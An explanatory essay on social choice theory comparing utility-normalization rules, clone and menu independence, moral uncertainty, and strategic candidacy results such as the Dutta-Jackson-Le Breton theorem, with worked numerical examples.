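Copying an option changes its share of the menu but not the utility gaps between options. On Ana and Ben's original menu, $x$, $y$ and $w$ were worth 10, 4 and 0 to Ana and 0, 8 and 10 to Ben. Ben's gap is 4/3 of Ana's between $x$ and $y$, equal to hers between $x$ and $w$, and half of hers between $y$ and $w$. With any number of copies, Ben's standard deviation divided by Ana's must stay between the lowest and highest of these ratios, 1/2 and 4/3. The compromise $y$ wins throughout that interval, so copying can't make it lose, although adding one option that was terrible for Ben did.

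The two camps don't have this protection, because the gap between $b$ and $c$ is 1 for $b$'s supporters and 0 for $a$'s, so there is no highest ratio.

### Armstrong's test for normalization rules

Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* tests five of the six rules for this weakness. It covers the one-person version of the problem, in which someone is unsure which utility function to follow. The options are policies, meaning complete plans for what to do in each situation that might arise. A rule has the property of cloning indifference if duplicating a policy doesn't change the result. Range normalization has this property, for the reason given above, but variance, max-mean, mean-min and mean absolute difference normalization do not.

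Armstrong also considers another kind of duplication, in which a menu distinguishes between situations that differ only in something nobody cares about, such as the color of the ink in a proposal. Suppose that rain and sunshine are equally likely, and that a plan must specify one of two actions for each. One person cares only about what the group does in the rain, and another cares just as strongly, but only about what it does in the sunshine. Their utilities have the same standard deviation across the four plans. Now suppose that plans may also specify different actions for sunny days with red ink and sunny days with blue ink, which are equally likely. There are now eight plans, and in half of them the group does what the second person wants on only half of the sunny days. These plans reduce the second person's standard deviation and so raise their weight by 41%, while the first person's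 weight stays the same.

This kind of redescription affects variance and mean absolute difference, but not range, max-mean or mean-min. Armstrong considers this "a big worry", since the world is full of irrelevant details and nobody could write a menu that left them all out. This sensitivity also lets whoever writes the menu shift weight without copying any particular option, by describing some situations in finer detail than others.

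Range normalization is the only one of the five that passes every test on which they differ. But Armstrong is reluctant to recommend it, because it is unclear why the worst possible outcome should matter so much, and finds max-mean more appealing. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer a version of variance normalization that weights the options by a measure. This measure could in principle give two clones, between them, the share that one option had before.

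### Near-copies

A simpler repair would be to keep variance normalization but count identical options only once. This stops only exact clones, so a manipulator can get around it by making the copy slightly worse. If $a'$ is worth 0.99 to $a$'s supporters instead of 1, it counts as a distinct option, and $b$ still wins by 219 to 201. Grouping similar options would require a similarity cutoff, and a manipulator could make the copy just different enough to fall outside it.

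Range normalization is much less sensitive to near-copies. If a copy differs from the original by at most 1% of each person's range, nobody's range can grow by more than 1%, so the weights hardly change. The result also changes little when most people see two options as identical but a few disagree. Only the weights of those who disagree can fall, and each of these people contributes at most one point to the difference between two options' totals. If they make up 3% of the group, the difference between the totals of two original options can change by at most three points for every hundred people.

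Ranked voting rules offer no comparable guarantee. Delemazure (2026) points out in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that perfect clones are unlikely in any large election because some voters always have unconventional preferences. The paper measures how far two candidates are from being clones by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other, and by the average number of other candidates that voters place between them. Instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule are independent of perfect clones, but with four or more candidates, none of them is independent of approximate clones in general, however small the departure from perfect cloning. With three candidates, a weaker form of independence holds if few enough voters separate the approximate clones.

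This standard is demanding, and range normalization would fail it too, because any change in the weights can tip a close enough contest. The methods differ in how large a lead the winner needs to be safe. Under instant-runoff voting, a few ballots can change who is eliminated in an early round, and therefore who wins, even if the final round was not close.

Approximate clones are less disruptive in real votes than in the worst cases. Delemazure examined votes from local Scottish elections, small deliberating juries and figure skating competitions, and found that approximate clones were common in some of these settings. The closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under rules that are independent of perfect clones. Independence of perfect clones therefore seems to help somewhat with near-copies in practice, even where no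 theorem guarantees it.

Rules other than range normalization can also ignore clones without having to identify them. Peitler and Schlag prove this by constructing another rule that satisfies their basic axioms and ignores redundant options. An option is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as the same lottery over the other options. Clones are redundant because everyone finds a clone exactly as good as a lottery that gives the original for certain. The rule first scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and finds the lottery that maximizes the product, across people, of one plus each person's utility. It then multiplies each person's weight by one plus their utility from that lottery.

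In the 100-against-95 example, the lottery selects $a$ with a probability of 0.54. The weights are 1.54 for $a$'s supporters and 1.46 for $b$'s, so $a$ wins by 154 to 139. This result is the same however many copies of $a$ the menu contains, because a clone makes no new combination of utilities possible and so doesn't change the lottery's value to anyone. The rule is rather contrived, but it means that a group cannot justify range normalization by resistance to clones alone, and also needs a reason to ignore moderate options that are not redundant.

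### Which weakness is worse?

Range normalization is unaffected by clones but fully vulnerable to a single extreme option, while variance normalization responds to both. Someone manipulating the result can also combine the two by adding an extreme option and then duplicating it. Adding one copy of the option $z$, worth 5 to Ana and −30 to Ben, raises Ana's weight relative to Ben's to 4 under range normalization and to 4.5 under variance normalization. Adding a second copy leaves the ratio at 4 under range normalization but raises it to 5.6 under variance normalization.

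Range normalization is not necessarily safer than variance normalization. A manipulator who can only copy existing proposals can't influence it, but one who can add a disastrous proposal may influence it more than they could influence variance normalization, particularly on a large menu. Copying is probably easier, because a slightly reworded version of a popular proposal looks harmless and is hard to rule out of order, whereas people are likely to ask why a proposal that would be terrible for some of them is on the menu. This favors range normalization where many similar options can easily appear, as they can among the AI-generated responses that people compare in preference data.

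### Which clone should win?

Independence of clones leaves open which clone should win. Composition consistency, a stronger condition from the 1990s, settles this too. It requires a voting rule to always give the same result whether it is applied once to the full field or in two stages. In the first stage, the rule treats each set of clones as a single candidate and chooses between these combined candidates. If a set of clones wins, the rule then chooses among its members, ignoring everyone else. Scoring rules, which include plurality and Borda, give candidates points according to their position on each ballot. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) notes that all scoring rules fail composition consistency.

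In 2025 Berker and co-authors found that most well-known rules that are independent of clones are not composition-consistent, though one variant of ranked pairs is. They also showed how to modify any voting rule that ignores candidates' names to make it composition-consistent. The modified rule works through nested sets of clones, choosing first between the largest sets and then within the winning one.

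Berker and co-authors interpret independence of clones and composition consistency in terms of candidates' incentives. Each candidate decides whether to run and wants the winner to be as similar to themselves as possible. Two candidates are more similar if a smaller set of clones contains both. If the voting rule is independent of clones, it is strategyproof for candidates, meaning that running is never worse than staying out, whatever the others do. Composition consistency corresponds to a stronger property, obvious strategyproofness. Under this property, when a candidate must decide, the worst result that could follow from running is at least as good as the best that could follow from staying out, so the candidate can see that running is never worse without reasoning through every case. The rule can choose the winner in stages, first between sets of clones and then within one, which makes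 the comparison easier.

Part of this also holds when utilities are added. Under range normalization, an exact clone neither harms nor helps anyone by entering. Under variance normalization, a clone of $a$ that entered the 100-against-95 contest would make $b$ win, so a potential clone who wanted $a$ or something like it to win would do better to stay out. Composition consistency makes no further difference for exact clones, since everyone is indifferent about which copy wins.

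The results for ranked clones do not carry over, because two options can be next to each other in everyone's ranking and still be far apart in value. Ana ranks $x$ first and $z$ second, and Ben ranks $x$ third and $z$ last. Nobody places another option between them, so $x$ and $z$ are clones in Tideman's sense. Yet adding $z$ changed the winner from $y$ to $x$ under range normalization, which violates independence of clones. Options can also be exact clones in utility without being clones in Tideman's sense. This happens with $a$ and its copy in the 100-against-95 example, because $b$'s supporters rank $c$ level with both.

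Arrow's example from the previous section shows that range normalization also fails composition consistency for ranked clones. All three people rank $x$ and $y$ next to each other and above $z$, so $x$ and $y$ are ranked clones, and together they beat $z$ unanimously. If the group then chooses between $x$ and $y$, with each person's range recalculated over those two, $x$ wins, but if it chooses from all three at once, $y$ wins. A committee that draws up a shortlist and normalizes over only the shortlist can therefore reach a different decision from one that considers every option together, even if the only option dropped is everyone's least favorite.

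## Can an aggregation rule avoid depending on the menu?

A committee that normalizes utilities over its shortlist can reverse its ranking of two options when other options are added or removed, because the shortlist sets each member's scale. A rule avoids this if it ranks any two options the same way whatever else is on the menu. Such rules exist, but they have to use people's preferences over options that are not on the menu, which Arrow's conditions forbid.

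### Two conditions that are easy to confuse

Peitler and Schlag distinguish two conditions that economists often conflate. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the group's ranking of the options on a menu not depend on people's preferences over options outside it. Menu independence requires that removing some options from the menu not change the ranking of the others.

Arrow stated only the first condition. He took the second for granted by assuming that the group uses a single ranking of all possible options for every menu. Peitler and Schlag know of only one earlier author who pointed this out, Amartya Sen in 1993. John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining has an axiom also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Peitler and Schlag note in an earlier version of their paper that it is a form of menu independence.

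*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives an example in which one person values options $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 1, 0 and 0 on the 0-1 scale, and another values them at 1/3, 1 and 0. The totals for $a$ and $b$ are 4/3 and 1, so $a$ wins. If the first person's utility for $b$ were 1/2 instead of 0, $b$ would win by 3/2 to 4/3, even though both people would still rank $a$ and $b$ as before.

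Now suppose $c$ is no longer available. Narrow normalization rescales both people's utilities over $a$ and $b$ alone, which gives a tie in both versions of the example. Removing $c$ changed the ranking of the other two, so narrow normalization violates menu independence. Broad normalization keeps $c$ in the reference set and preserves the original rankings. But the choice between $a$ and $b$ then depends on how the first person compares $b$ with the unavailable $c$, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

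### Why no rule satisfies both

Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can satisfy both conditions together with three others. The first is that the group's preferences obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The second is the strong Pareto condition, which means that if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so does the group. The third is anonymity, which means that the group's ranking doesn't change if people swap preferences with each other.

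We can see the conflict with two people and three options. If a rule satisfies both independence conditions, we can find its ranking of $x$ and $y$ by removing all other options from the menu and ignoring people's preferences about them. The ranking then depends only on which of the two each person prefers. It can't reflect how strongly they prefer it, because everyone who prefers $x$ to $y$ ranks the gambles between them in the same way.

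Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about two options and everyone else is indifferent between all options. By anonymity, the result doesn't depend on which of them prefers which option. So for each pair of options, the rule must always settle such a disagreement the same way, either with a tie or in favor of one particular option.

The result can't be a tie for every pair of options on which Ana and Ben disagree. Suppose Ana ranks the options $x$, $y$, $w$ and Ben ranks them $y$, $w$, $x$. They disagree about $x$ and $y$ and about $x$ and $w$. If $x$ ties with both $y$ and $w$, then $y$ and $w$ must tie with each other, but Ana and Ben both prefer $y$ to $w$.

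So at least one pair has a fixed winner. Suppose $x$ beats $y$ whenever Ana and Ben disagree about them. With the same rankings as before, $x$ beats $y$, and $y$ beats $w$ unanimously, so $x$ beats $w$, and they disagree about that pair too. If Ana instead ranks the options $w$, $x$, $y$ and Ben ranks them $y$, $w$, $x$, then $w$ beats $x$ unanimously and $x$ beats $y$, so $w$ beats $y$ even though they disagree about that pair. In general, if one option beats another whenever Ana and Ben disagree about them, then in any disagreement the winner also beats any third option, and any third option beats the loser. Since $x$ beats $w$, the third option $y$ must also beat $w$ when they disagree, which contradicts the result that $w$ beats $y$.

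Giving up menu independence does not avoid this result if the group's ranking of each pair can still depend only on how people rank that pair. Peitler and Schlag credit Sen with showing this in 1993. A rule therefore needs to consider third options, whether or not they are on the menu. The impossibility also assumes that the rule has only people's preferences to work with. If people's utilities had a common unit, we could add them in that unit, and no other option, on or off the menu, would affect how two options compared.

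### The two representation theorems

Peitler and Schlag relax each condition as little as they can, using the comparable options described earlier. An option is comparable to others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over them. On Ana and Ben's original menu, $x$, $y$ and $w$ were worth 10, 4 and 0 to Ana and 0, 8 and 10 to Ben. Ana finds $y$ as good as a 40% chance of $x$ and a 60% chance of $w$. Ben finds it as good as a 20% chance of $x$ and an 80% chance of $w$. So $y$ is comparable to $x$ and $w$, even though the two lotteries differ. The option $z$, worth −30 to Ben, is not comparable to the other three, because no lottery over them is that bad for him.

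The first theorem is the earlier result that singles out range normalization over the menu. It keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives and limits menu independence to the removal of comparable options. The second theorem keeps menu independence and weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives. The weaker condition says that changing people's preferences about options outside the menu must not affect the ranking, provided those options are comparable to all the others both before and after the change. The only rule left is range normalization over all possible options.

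Under the second rule, a chair who draws up the menu can add or drop any option, comparable or not, without affecting how the others rank. The chair can still change the result by removing the winner or adding an option that wins, but not by adding or removing a losing option.

Ana and Ben's menu also illustrates the proof of the first theorem. If the menu contains only $x$ and $w$, each option is best for one person and worst for the other. Peitler and Schlag call such options polar. If Ana and Ben swapped preferences, anonymity would require the same ranking. But swapping their preferences has the same effect as swapping the labels on $x$ and $w$. Peitler and Schlag show that the axioms make labels irrelevant here, so the group must be indifferent between the two. It remains indifferent when $y$ is added, because $y$ is comparable. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility is a weighted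 sum of Ana's and Ben's. On the 0-1 scale, this sum equals Ana's weight for $x$ and Ben's weight for $w$, so the weights must be equal because the group is indifferent. For menus without polar options, the proof adds imaginary ones at the ends of everyone's scale and later removes them.

Like the first theorem, the second requires at least $2n+4$ possible options for $n$ people, though the menu can be much shorter. With fewer than $2n+1$ possible options, other rules also satisfy the axioms, because $n$ people can have up to $2n$ different best and worst options between them. Every option may then be at the end of someone's scale, so a condition about comparable options may not apply to any of them.

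Both theorems need all of their axioms. For instance, if the group's preferences didn't have to obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the group could rank options by how well the worst-off person does on the 0-1 scale, though that rule would still need a reference set.

### Cutting the menu to two options

On a menu of two options, every narrow method turns into a majority vote, just as range normalization does. With only $x$ and $y$ available, a person's measured spread is the gap between them multiplied by some constant $c$. The constant is 1 for the range and 1/2 for the standard deviation, and it is the same for everyone. For anyone who isn't indifferent,

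$$\frac{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}{s_i} = \frac{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}{c\,|u_i(x)-u_i(y)|} = \pm\frac{1}{c}$$

A majority vote between $x$ and $y$ gives someone who slightly prefers $x$ the same weight as someone for whom $y$ would be a catastrophe. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$, and $z$ beats $x$.

Suppose that a village can afford a pool, a library or a park, and that three residents value them as follows.

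| Resident | Pool | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fay | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

With all three options on the menu, the library wins easily. But if the choice is only between the pool and the library, Dana and Fay outvote Eli and the pool wins. The library beats the park and the park beats the pool, each by two to one, so the group's pairwise preferences form a cycle.

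A chair who wants the pool to win only needs to leave out the park. With all three options, Dana and Fay's preference for the pool over the library counts for 0.2 in total, and Eli's opposite preference counts for 1. Without the park, Dana and Fay's preference counts for 2 and Eli's for 1. The chair could also keep all three options and hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second. The option that enters last wins, so the chair would hold the first vote between the library and the park, which the library wins, and the second between the library and the pool.

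*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that every narrow method can produce cycles of this kind. The proof uses a person who has 40% credence in one moral theory and 30% in each of two others. The theories' rankings rotate as the villagers' do, and the winning sides in the cycle's three pairwise comparisons hold 70%, 70% and 60% of the credence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this a reason to reject narrow normalization, though not necessarily a decisive one.

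Broad normalization can't produce a cycle, because each option has a single total that doesn't depend on the other options available. If the scales in the table cover every option that might arise, the library beats the pool by 1.9 to 1.1 whether or not the park is available. Peitler and Schlag think this matters particularly for policymakers, who often have to decide yes or no on one proposal after another and should do so consistently.

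### Lockhart and Sepielli

Moral philosophers have argued about the same problem in Lockhart's narrow version of range normalization, which he called the principle of equity among moral theories. Sepielli raises four objections to the principle, the first of which is that it violates menu independence.

A second objection is that the principle assigns values inconsistently, for people as well as for theories. One unit of Ana's utility counts as much as one of Ben's on their original menu, but as much as four of his once $z$ is added. These exchange rates can't both be true. The objection is strong if the rescaled numbers are supposed to measure how much people or theories have at stake. It is weaker if the numbers are only meant to divide influence fairly in each decision, because a fair share can differ from one decision to the next.

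But Sepielli also objects that the principle can lead to a dominated course of action, and this objection applies even when the aim is only fairness. Gustafsson gives an example that concerns a simpler approach, which is to follow whichever theory one has the most credence in. Suppose that someone gives two theories equal credence and is about to hear a new argument that will raise one of them to 60%. They will then choose between a safe action, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory that the argument supported and 1 on the other. Following the more credible theory means taking the risky action in either case. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument supports it, so the expected value of this plan is

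$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$$

The second theory gives the same figure. Always choosing the safe action would be worth 4 on both theories, so the plan is worse according to each.

With two theories that disagree about two actions, every narrow method also follows the more credible theory, so they all fail here. Broad normalization would help by measuring each theory's range over the outcomes of both possible choices. Both scales would then run from 1 to 5, and the safe action would score 0.75 against 0.6 for the risky one. This may not be a complete answer, though, because Gustafsson's objection is not limited to narrow methods.

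Sepielli's remaining objection is that the principle is arbitrary, because it equalizes the best and worst values when it could instead equalize, say, the best and the average. Sen made the same complaint about the 0-1 scale, and it applies to both broad and narrow normalization.

An objection about stakes is more specific to narrow methods. Sepielli's (2006) *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* criticized the principle for treating theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake in a situation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues agree, and think this matters even more than the cycles. Whether to lie could be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian, but narrow normalization gives both theories the same spread in every decision. Similarly, when it is applied to people, someone who barely cares where the village builds its pool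 gets as much say as the person who lives next door.

Lockhart's narrow normalization has a practical advantage because it only requires knowing how the available options compare. Broad normalization requires at least a rough idea of where those options fall among all the options that might arise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this but reply that they are looking for a criterion of what is right, which need not be easy to apply. That reply is less helpful to a group that needs a workable procedure.

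Sepielli also finds serious flaws in the version that extends the reference set to everything conceivable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that this version has difficulty with the many moral views on which an option's value depends on what else is available. They prefer to average the spread over the decisions someone might face, weighted by how likely each was to arise. How to choose the larger set is a separate problem, but any set that stays fixed from one decision to the next removes the cycles.

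### When should other options matter?

The strongest case against Arrow's stated condition is Pearce's example of five children, in which curing one child means taking a toy from each of the other four. If only the two options on the menu may count, a rule can't distinguish this choice from one in which all five children are arguing about a single toy. To see the difference, we need to know how each child would compare losing a toy with something much worse, such as dying, even though neither option involves the death of any of the other four. The example supports using preferences over options outside the menu, but it gives no reason to let the ranking change when the menu does.

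Options outside the menu can also matter when nobody's life is at risk. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist with no production costs who sells to students and adults. If the law allows charging different prices, the firm charges students \$20 and adults \$35. Otherwise it charges everyone \$30. The table shows each group's consumer surplus, which is how much more the buyers would be willing to pay than they do.

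| Group | Separate prices | One price | If the product were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | \$10,000 | \$2,500 | \$40,000 |
| Adults | \$61,250 | \$80,000 | \$245,000 |

Adding up the dollars favors a single price, by \$82,500 to \$71,250. Narrow normalization over the two policies favors whichever group is larger. For broad normalization, Peitler and Schlag set the top of each scale at the surplus buyers would get if the price equaled the production cost, which is zero here, and the bottom at no surplus. Moving to a single price then lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' score from 0.25 to about 0.33. The students lose more than twice as much as the adults gain, so broad normalization favors separate prices as long as students make up at least about 29% of the buyers. If students make up 40%, broad normalization favors allowing separate prices, while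 narrow normalization favors banning them. Giving the product away is not one of the two policies, but using it as a benchmark still helps show how much each group has to lose.

Sen's apple example is an argument against menu independence. A dinner guest can take the last apple from the basket or take nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had been a second apple, the same guest would have taken one. Adding an option reverses the choice, and the reversal is not irrational.

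But this differs from the dependence that narrow normalization introduces. The second apple changes what it means to take the first, because doing so no longer leaves the basket empty. If we describe "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" as two different options, the person's preferences are consistent across menus. When $z$ changed the winner from $y$ to $x$, Ana's and Ben's weights changed, but their opinions of $x$ and $y$ did not. The apple example therefore gives a reason to describe options carefully, or to let people's own valuations depend on the menu, but not to change how much each person counts.

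Peitler and Schlag have a better argument for menu dependence in bargaining. They see a fair agreement as a compromise that gives each person a reasonable share of what they could achieve together. If a new and mutually acceptable deal becomes possible, what each person can reasonably hope for may change, and so may the fair compromise. The menu is therefore relevant to what is fair, at least if the available deals don't depend on what one party chooses to put forward. Peitler and Schlag also suggest normalizing over the menu when a group knows nothing about people's preferences outside it, or when the setting puts no natural limits on how good or bad outcomes could be.

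When a group does know more, however, narrow normalization makes it ignore what it knows. Once the villagers have considered the park, everyone can see that Dana hardly cares whether the village builds the pool or the library. Taking the park off the menu multiplies her weight by ten, even though she cares no more than before. The chair has only stopped the rule from using what the group already knew, without adding any information or changing either remaining project. A new option can reveal how strongly people feel, but that is a reason to keep it in the reference set after it leaves the menu.

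## When does it pay to enter or withdraw an option that cannot win?

In the examples so far, a chair or an unnamed manipulator changed the menu. But options often come from people who propose them and can usually withdraw them. Politicians, for example, decide whether to run for office. *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) mentions online platforms where citizens can suggest options and withdraw them.

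People who propose an option may care about the result even if their own option cannot win. In the 2017 French presidential election, the centrist Bayrou withdrew to help Macron reach the second round. Brill and Conitzer, in *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy*, give an example of how withdrawing can help. Candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$, ordered politically from left to right, are the favorites of three, two and four voters respectively. Under plurality voting, $c$ wins. If $a$ withdraws, her three supporters vote for $b$, who then beats $c$ by five to four. Since $a$ prefers $b$ to $c$, she does better by not running.

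### The theorem of Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton

*Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) provides the standard model of this behavior. The model has at least three potential candidates and at least two voters. Everyone, including the candidates, ranks all the potential candidates without ties, and each candidate ranks herself first. The candidates decide whether to run, and a voting rule then picks one winner from those who do. The rule may depend only on how the voters rank the candidates who are running.

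A rule is candidate stable if, when all potential candidates run, none of them could get a winner she prefers by withdrawing. Everyone running is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no candidate gains by changing only her own decision. A rule satisfies unanimity if a candidate wins whenever every voter prefers her to all the others running.

The theorem states that if no candidate is also a voter and a rule satisfies unanimity and candidate stability, then there is a dictator, a voter whose favorite wins whenever all the potential candidates run, or all but one. So under any rule that satisfies unanimity and has no such dictator, a losing candidate gains by withdrawing for some preferences. The dictator need not control elections with fewer candidates, because candidate stability only compares the full field with fields that lack one candidate.

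When two or more candidates vote and each ranks herself first, the voters can never agree on a favorite, so every rule trivially satisfies unanimity. Dutta and colleagues therefore ignore candidates' votes for themselves when checking for unanimity. They also strengthen candidate stability to require that a loser's withdrawal never changes the winner, even if she would dislike the change. Every rule that meets both conditions has a dictator who is not a candidate, so no rule meets them if all the voters are candidates.

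### Why the theorem holds

The original proof is long, but Ehlers and Weymark (2001) give a shorter one in *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice*. It starts with a losing candidate $c$ whose withdrawal changes the winner from $a$ to $b$. Because $c$ is not a voter, the rule ignores her preferences, so she might well prefer $b$ to $a$ and gain by withdrawing. A candidate stable rule must therefore keep the same winner when any one loser leaves the full field.

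Next, we show that a candidate can't win if every voter prefers some other running candidate to her. Suppose that everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, but $y$ wins when all the candidates run. If we remove another candidate, $d$, $y$ still wins because $d$ was a loser. While $d$ is out, we can move her to the bottom of every voter's ranking, which doesn't change the winner because the rule ignores preferences about absent candidates. Now we bring $d$ back. If somebody other than $y$ or $d$ won, then $d$ would be a loser, and removing her again would leave that person as the winner. But $y$ wins without $d$, so the winner must be $y$ or $d$.

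If we repeat this for all the remaining candidates, the winner must always be $y$ or someone we have moved to the bottom. By the end, everyone ranks $x$ first, but $x$ does not win, which violates unanimity. The same argument covers races with one candidate missing. If $y$ won such a race even though everyone preferred $x$ to $y$, we could bring the missing candidate back at the bottom of every ranking. The winner would then be $y$ or the returning candidate, and everyone prefers $x$ to both.

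The rest of the proof uses a version of Arrow's theorem. Arrow's original result relies on choices from small menus, such as pairs, and with ten candidates, candidate stability implies nothing about those choices. But David Grether and Charles Plott proved in 1982 that Arrow's conclusion still holds when a rule only has to choose from large menus, for instance those with at most one option missing. Their theorem requires the rule to choose consistently when options are removed from the menu, to ignore preferences about absent options, and never to choose an option if everyone prefers another one on the menu. The rule meets all three requirements, so it must have a dictator.

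In their 1998 draft, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton mention Grether and Plott's theorem but dismiss it as unhelpful because unanimity is weaker than the last of these requirements. Ehlers and Weymark showed that unanimity is enough when combined with the other assumptions.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem proves that a losing candidate will sometimes have a reason to withdraw, but does not establish how often. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. If voters' preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, any rule that elects her is candidate stable, because she still beats everyone else after a loser leaves. The proof also assumes that a losing candidate might have any preference between the others. The clone-based model in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025), described earlier, restricts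 these preferences. Under that restriction, rules that are independent of clones are candidate stable, but plurality is not.

Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, used simulations to estimate how often these incentives arise. The simulations placed voters and candidates at random in a space of political issues and tested whether any one candidate could improve the result for herself by leaving, or by entering without winning. Losing candidates had a reason to leave most often under plurality and a reason to enter most often under Borda. Under minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, both incentives were very rare because they arise only when majority preferences form a cycle.

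Allowing ties does not help much either. Eraslan and McLennan (2004), in *Strategic Candidacy for Multivalued Voting Procedures*, study rules that may return several winners and voters who may be indifferent between candidates. Their stability condition requires that if a candidate withdraws from the full field, the other winners stay the same, unless she was the only winner. Together with a weak form of unanimity, this leads to a serial dictatorship, in which one voter narrows the field to her favorites, another picks his favorites among those, and so on. This conclusion is weaker than the original only because the dictator may leave part of the decision to others when she is indifferent.

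Eraslan and McLennan's condition does not refer to candidates' preferences, so to say whether a candidate gains by withdrawing, we also need to know how she compares sets of winners. Ehlers and Weymark describe work by Carmelo Rodríguez-Álvarez in which candidates judge a set by its expected utility, using the probability that each tied candidate will be the final winner. If no candidate votes, the original theorem still holds.

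### What changes when the rule adds utilities

The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so, as Green-Armytage notes, it does not apply to approval or range voting. Adding utilities with a common unit is candidate stable, because no option's total depends on the other options, and it satisfies unanimity without having a dictator. Broad normalization shares these properties as long as the reference set stays fixed when options leave the menu. It avoids the theorem by using information the theorem excludes, namely the strength of people's preferences and their views about options not on the menu.

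Narrow normalization also uses the strength of preferences, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But it still isn't candidate stable. Suppose a contractor would be paid to carry out $z$, which is terrible for Ben, and she prefers $x$ to $y$. Option $z$ can't win, because $x$ dominates it, but she should propose it anyway, since adding it changes the winner from $y$ to $x$. If she preferred $y$ to $x$ and $z$ were already on the menu, she should withdraw it. Adding copies of $w$ extends the example to any larger number of options, since clones don't affect range normalization.

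A spoiler usually takes first-choice votes from another candidate, as Charlotte did from Michelle in the class election. Nobody's first choice is $z$, so adding it would change nothing under plurality or instant-runoff voting. It does change the result under the Borda rule. Without $z$, the other three options tie with 2 points each. With $z$, $x$ gets 4 points, $y$ and $w$ get 3 each, and $z$ gets 2. But Borda would give the same result if $z$ were only slightly worse for Ben than $x$. Under range normalization, Ben loses more influence the worse $z$ is for him, so the contractor doesn't need anyone to support her proposal, as long as it would be very bad for someone.

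With three options, every narrow method can fail in another way, because it becomes a majority vote once one option is withdrawn. If majority preferences form a cycle, whichever option wins from the full menu would lose head to head to one of the others, and the sponsor of the third option can make that other option win by withdrawing. For example, if the village would choose a library over a pool and a park when all three are on the menu, but a majority prefers the pool to the library, a sponsor of the park who shares that preference could make the pool win by withdrawing the park.

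### Which sets of entrants are stable?

A field of candidates is stable if nobody in the race gains by leaving it and nobody outside gains by entering. Even if some candidates would rather not run when everyone else does, a smaller field may be stable. Lang and colleagues asked which common voting rules always have at least one stable field, assuming sincere voting and an odd number of voters. For most rules, the answer depends on the number of potential candidates.

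| Rule | Who wins | Number of candidates for which a stable field always exists |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | most first places | up to 3 |
| Veto | fewest last places | up to 3 |
| Plurality with runoff | majority winner between the top two in first places | up to 3 |
| Instant-runoff | last one left after eliminations | up to 3 |
| Borda | most points for rivals ranked lower | up to 4 |
| Minimax | smallest worst head-to-head defeat | up to 4 |
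| Uncovered set | someone who beats each rival, or beats somebody who beats that rival | up to 4 |
| Top cycle | a member of the smallest group that beats everyone outside it | up to 6 |
| Copeland | most head-to-head wins | any number |

Many of the negative results come from a computer search. Earlier work had shown that under most scoring rules with four candidates, voters' preferences can produce any pattern of winners across the possible sets of running candidates. Lang and colleagues therefore searched for a pattern, together with the candidates' own preferences, that would always give at least one candidate a reason to enter or withdraw, whoever was running. They found one, and for plurality they constructed a 13-voter election that produces it.

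Under Copeland's rule, there is always a stable field that elects the same candidate, $c$, as the full field. It consists of $c$ and the candidates she beats. Since $c$ beats everyone else in this field, she wins even if some of them withdraw. Any outsider who enters beats $c$, but $c$ still has all the wins she had in the full field, and no other candidate can have more wins than in the full field. So no one can overtake $c$. Anyone who ties with her must also have tied with her in the full field, and the same tie-breaking order favors $c$ in both cases.

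But candidates may never reach this field. In one example with five candidates, $d$ withdraws from the full field, then $a$ withdraws, $d$ returns, and $a$ returns. Each time, the candidate who moves prefers the new winner to the previous one, yet the four moves lead back to the full field. Stability is also harder to achieve if candidates can coordinate. With three or more candidates, almost every common rule sometimes has no field that is safe from joint moves.

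Strategic entry can also produce poor results. Many committees vote by successive elimination, in which two options face each other, the winner faces the next option, and so on. If voters look ahead and the field is fixed, this procedure never elects a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate. Dutta and colleagues showed that it can elect such a candidate when candidates choose whether to enter. Brill and Conitzer proved that finding which candidates could win in this way is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

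### When voters are strategic too

Brill and Conitzer also drop the assumption that people vote sincerely. Their candidates stand on a line, and each voter likes candidates less the further they stand to either side of the voter's favorite. With an odd number of voters, there is always a Condorcet winner, but plurality may not elect her. Suppose five candidates, from left to right, are the favorites of 11, 3, 3, 3 and 3 voters. The leftmost candidate wins, even though the second would beat anyone head to head. No losing candidate can change the result by withdrawing alone, but if the three candidates on the right all withdraw, the second wins by 12 to 11.

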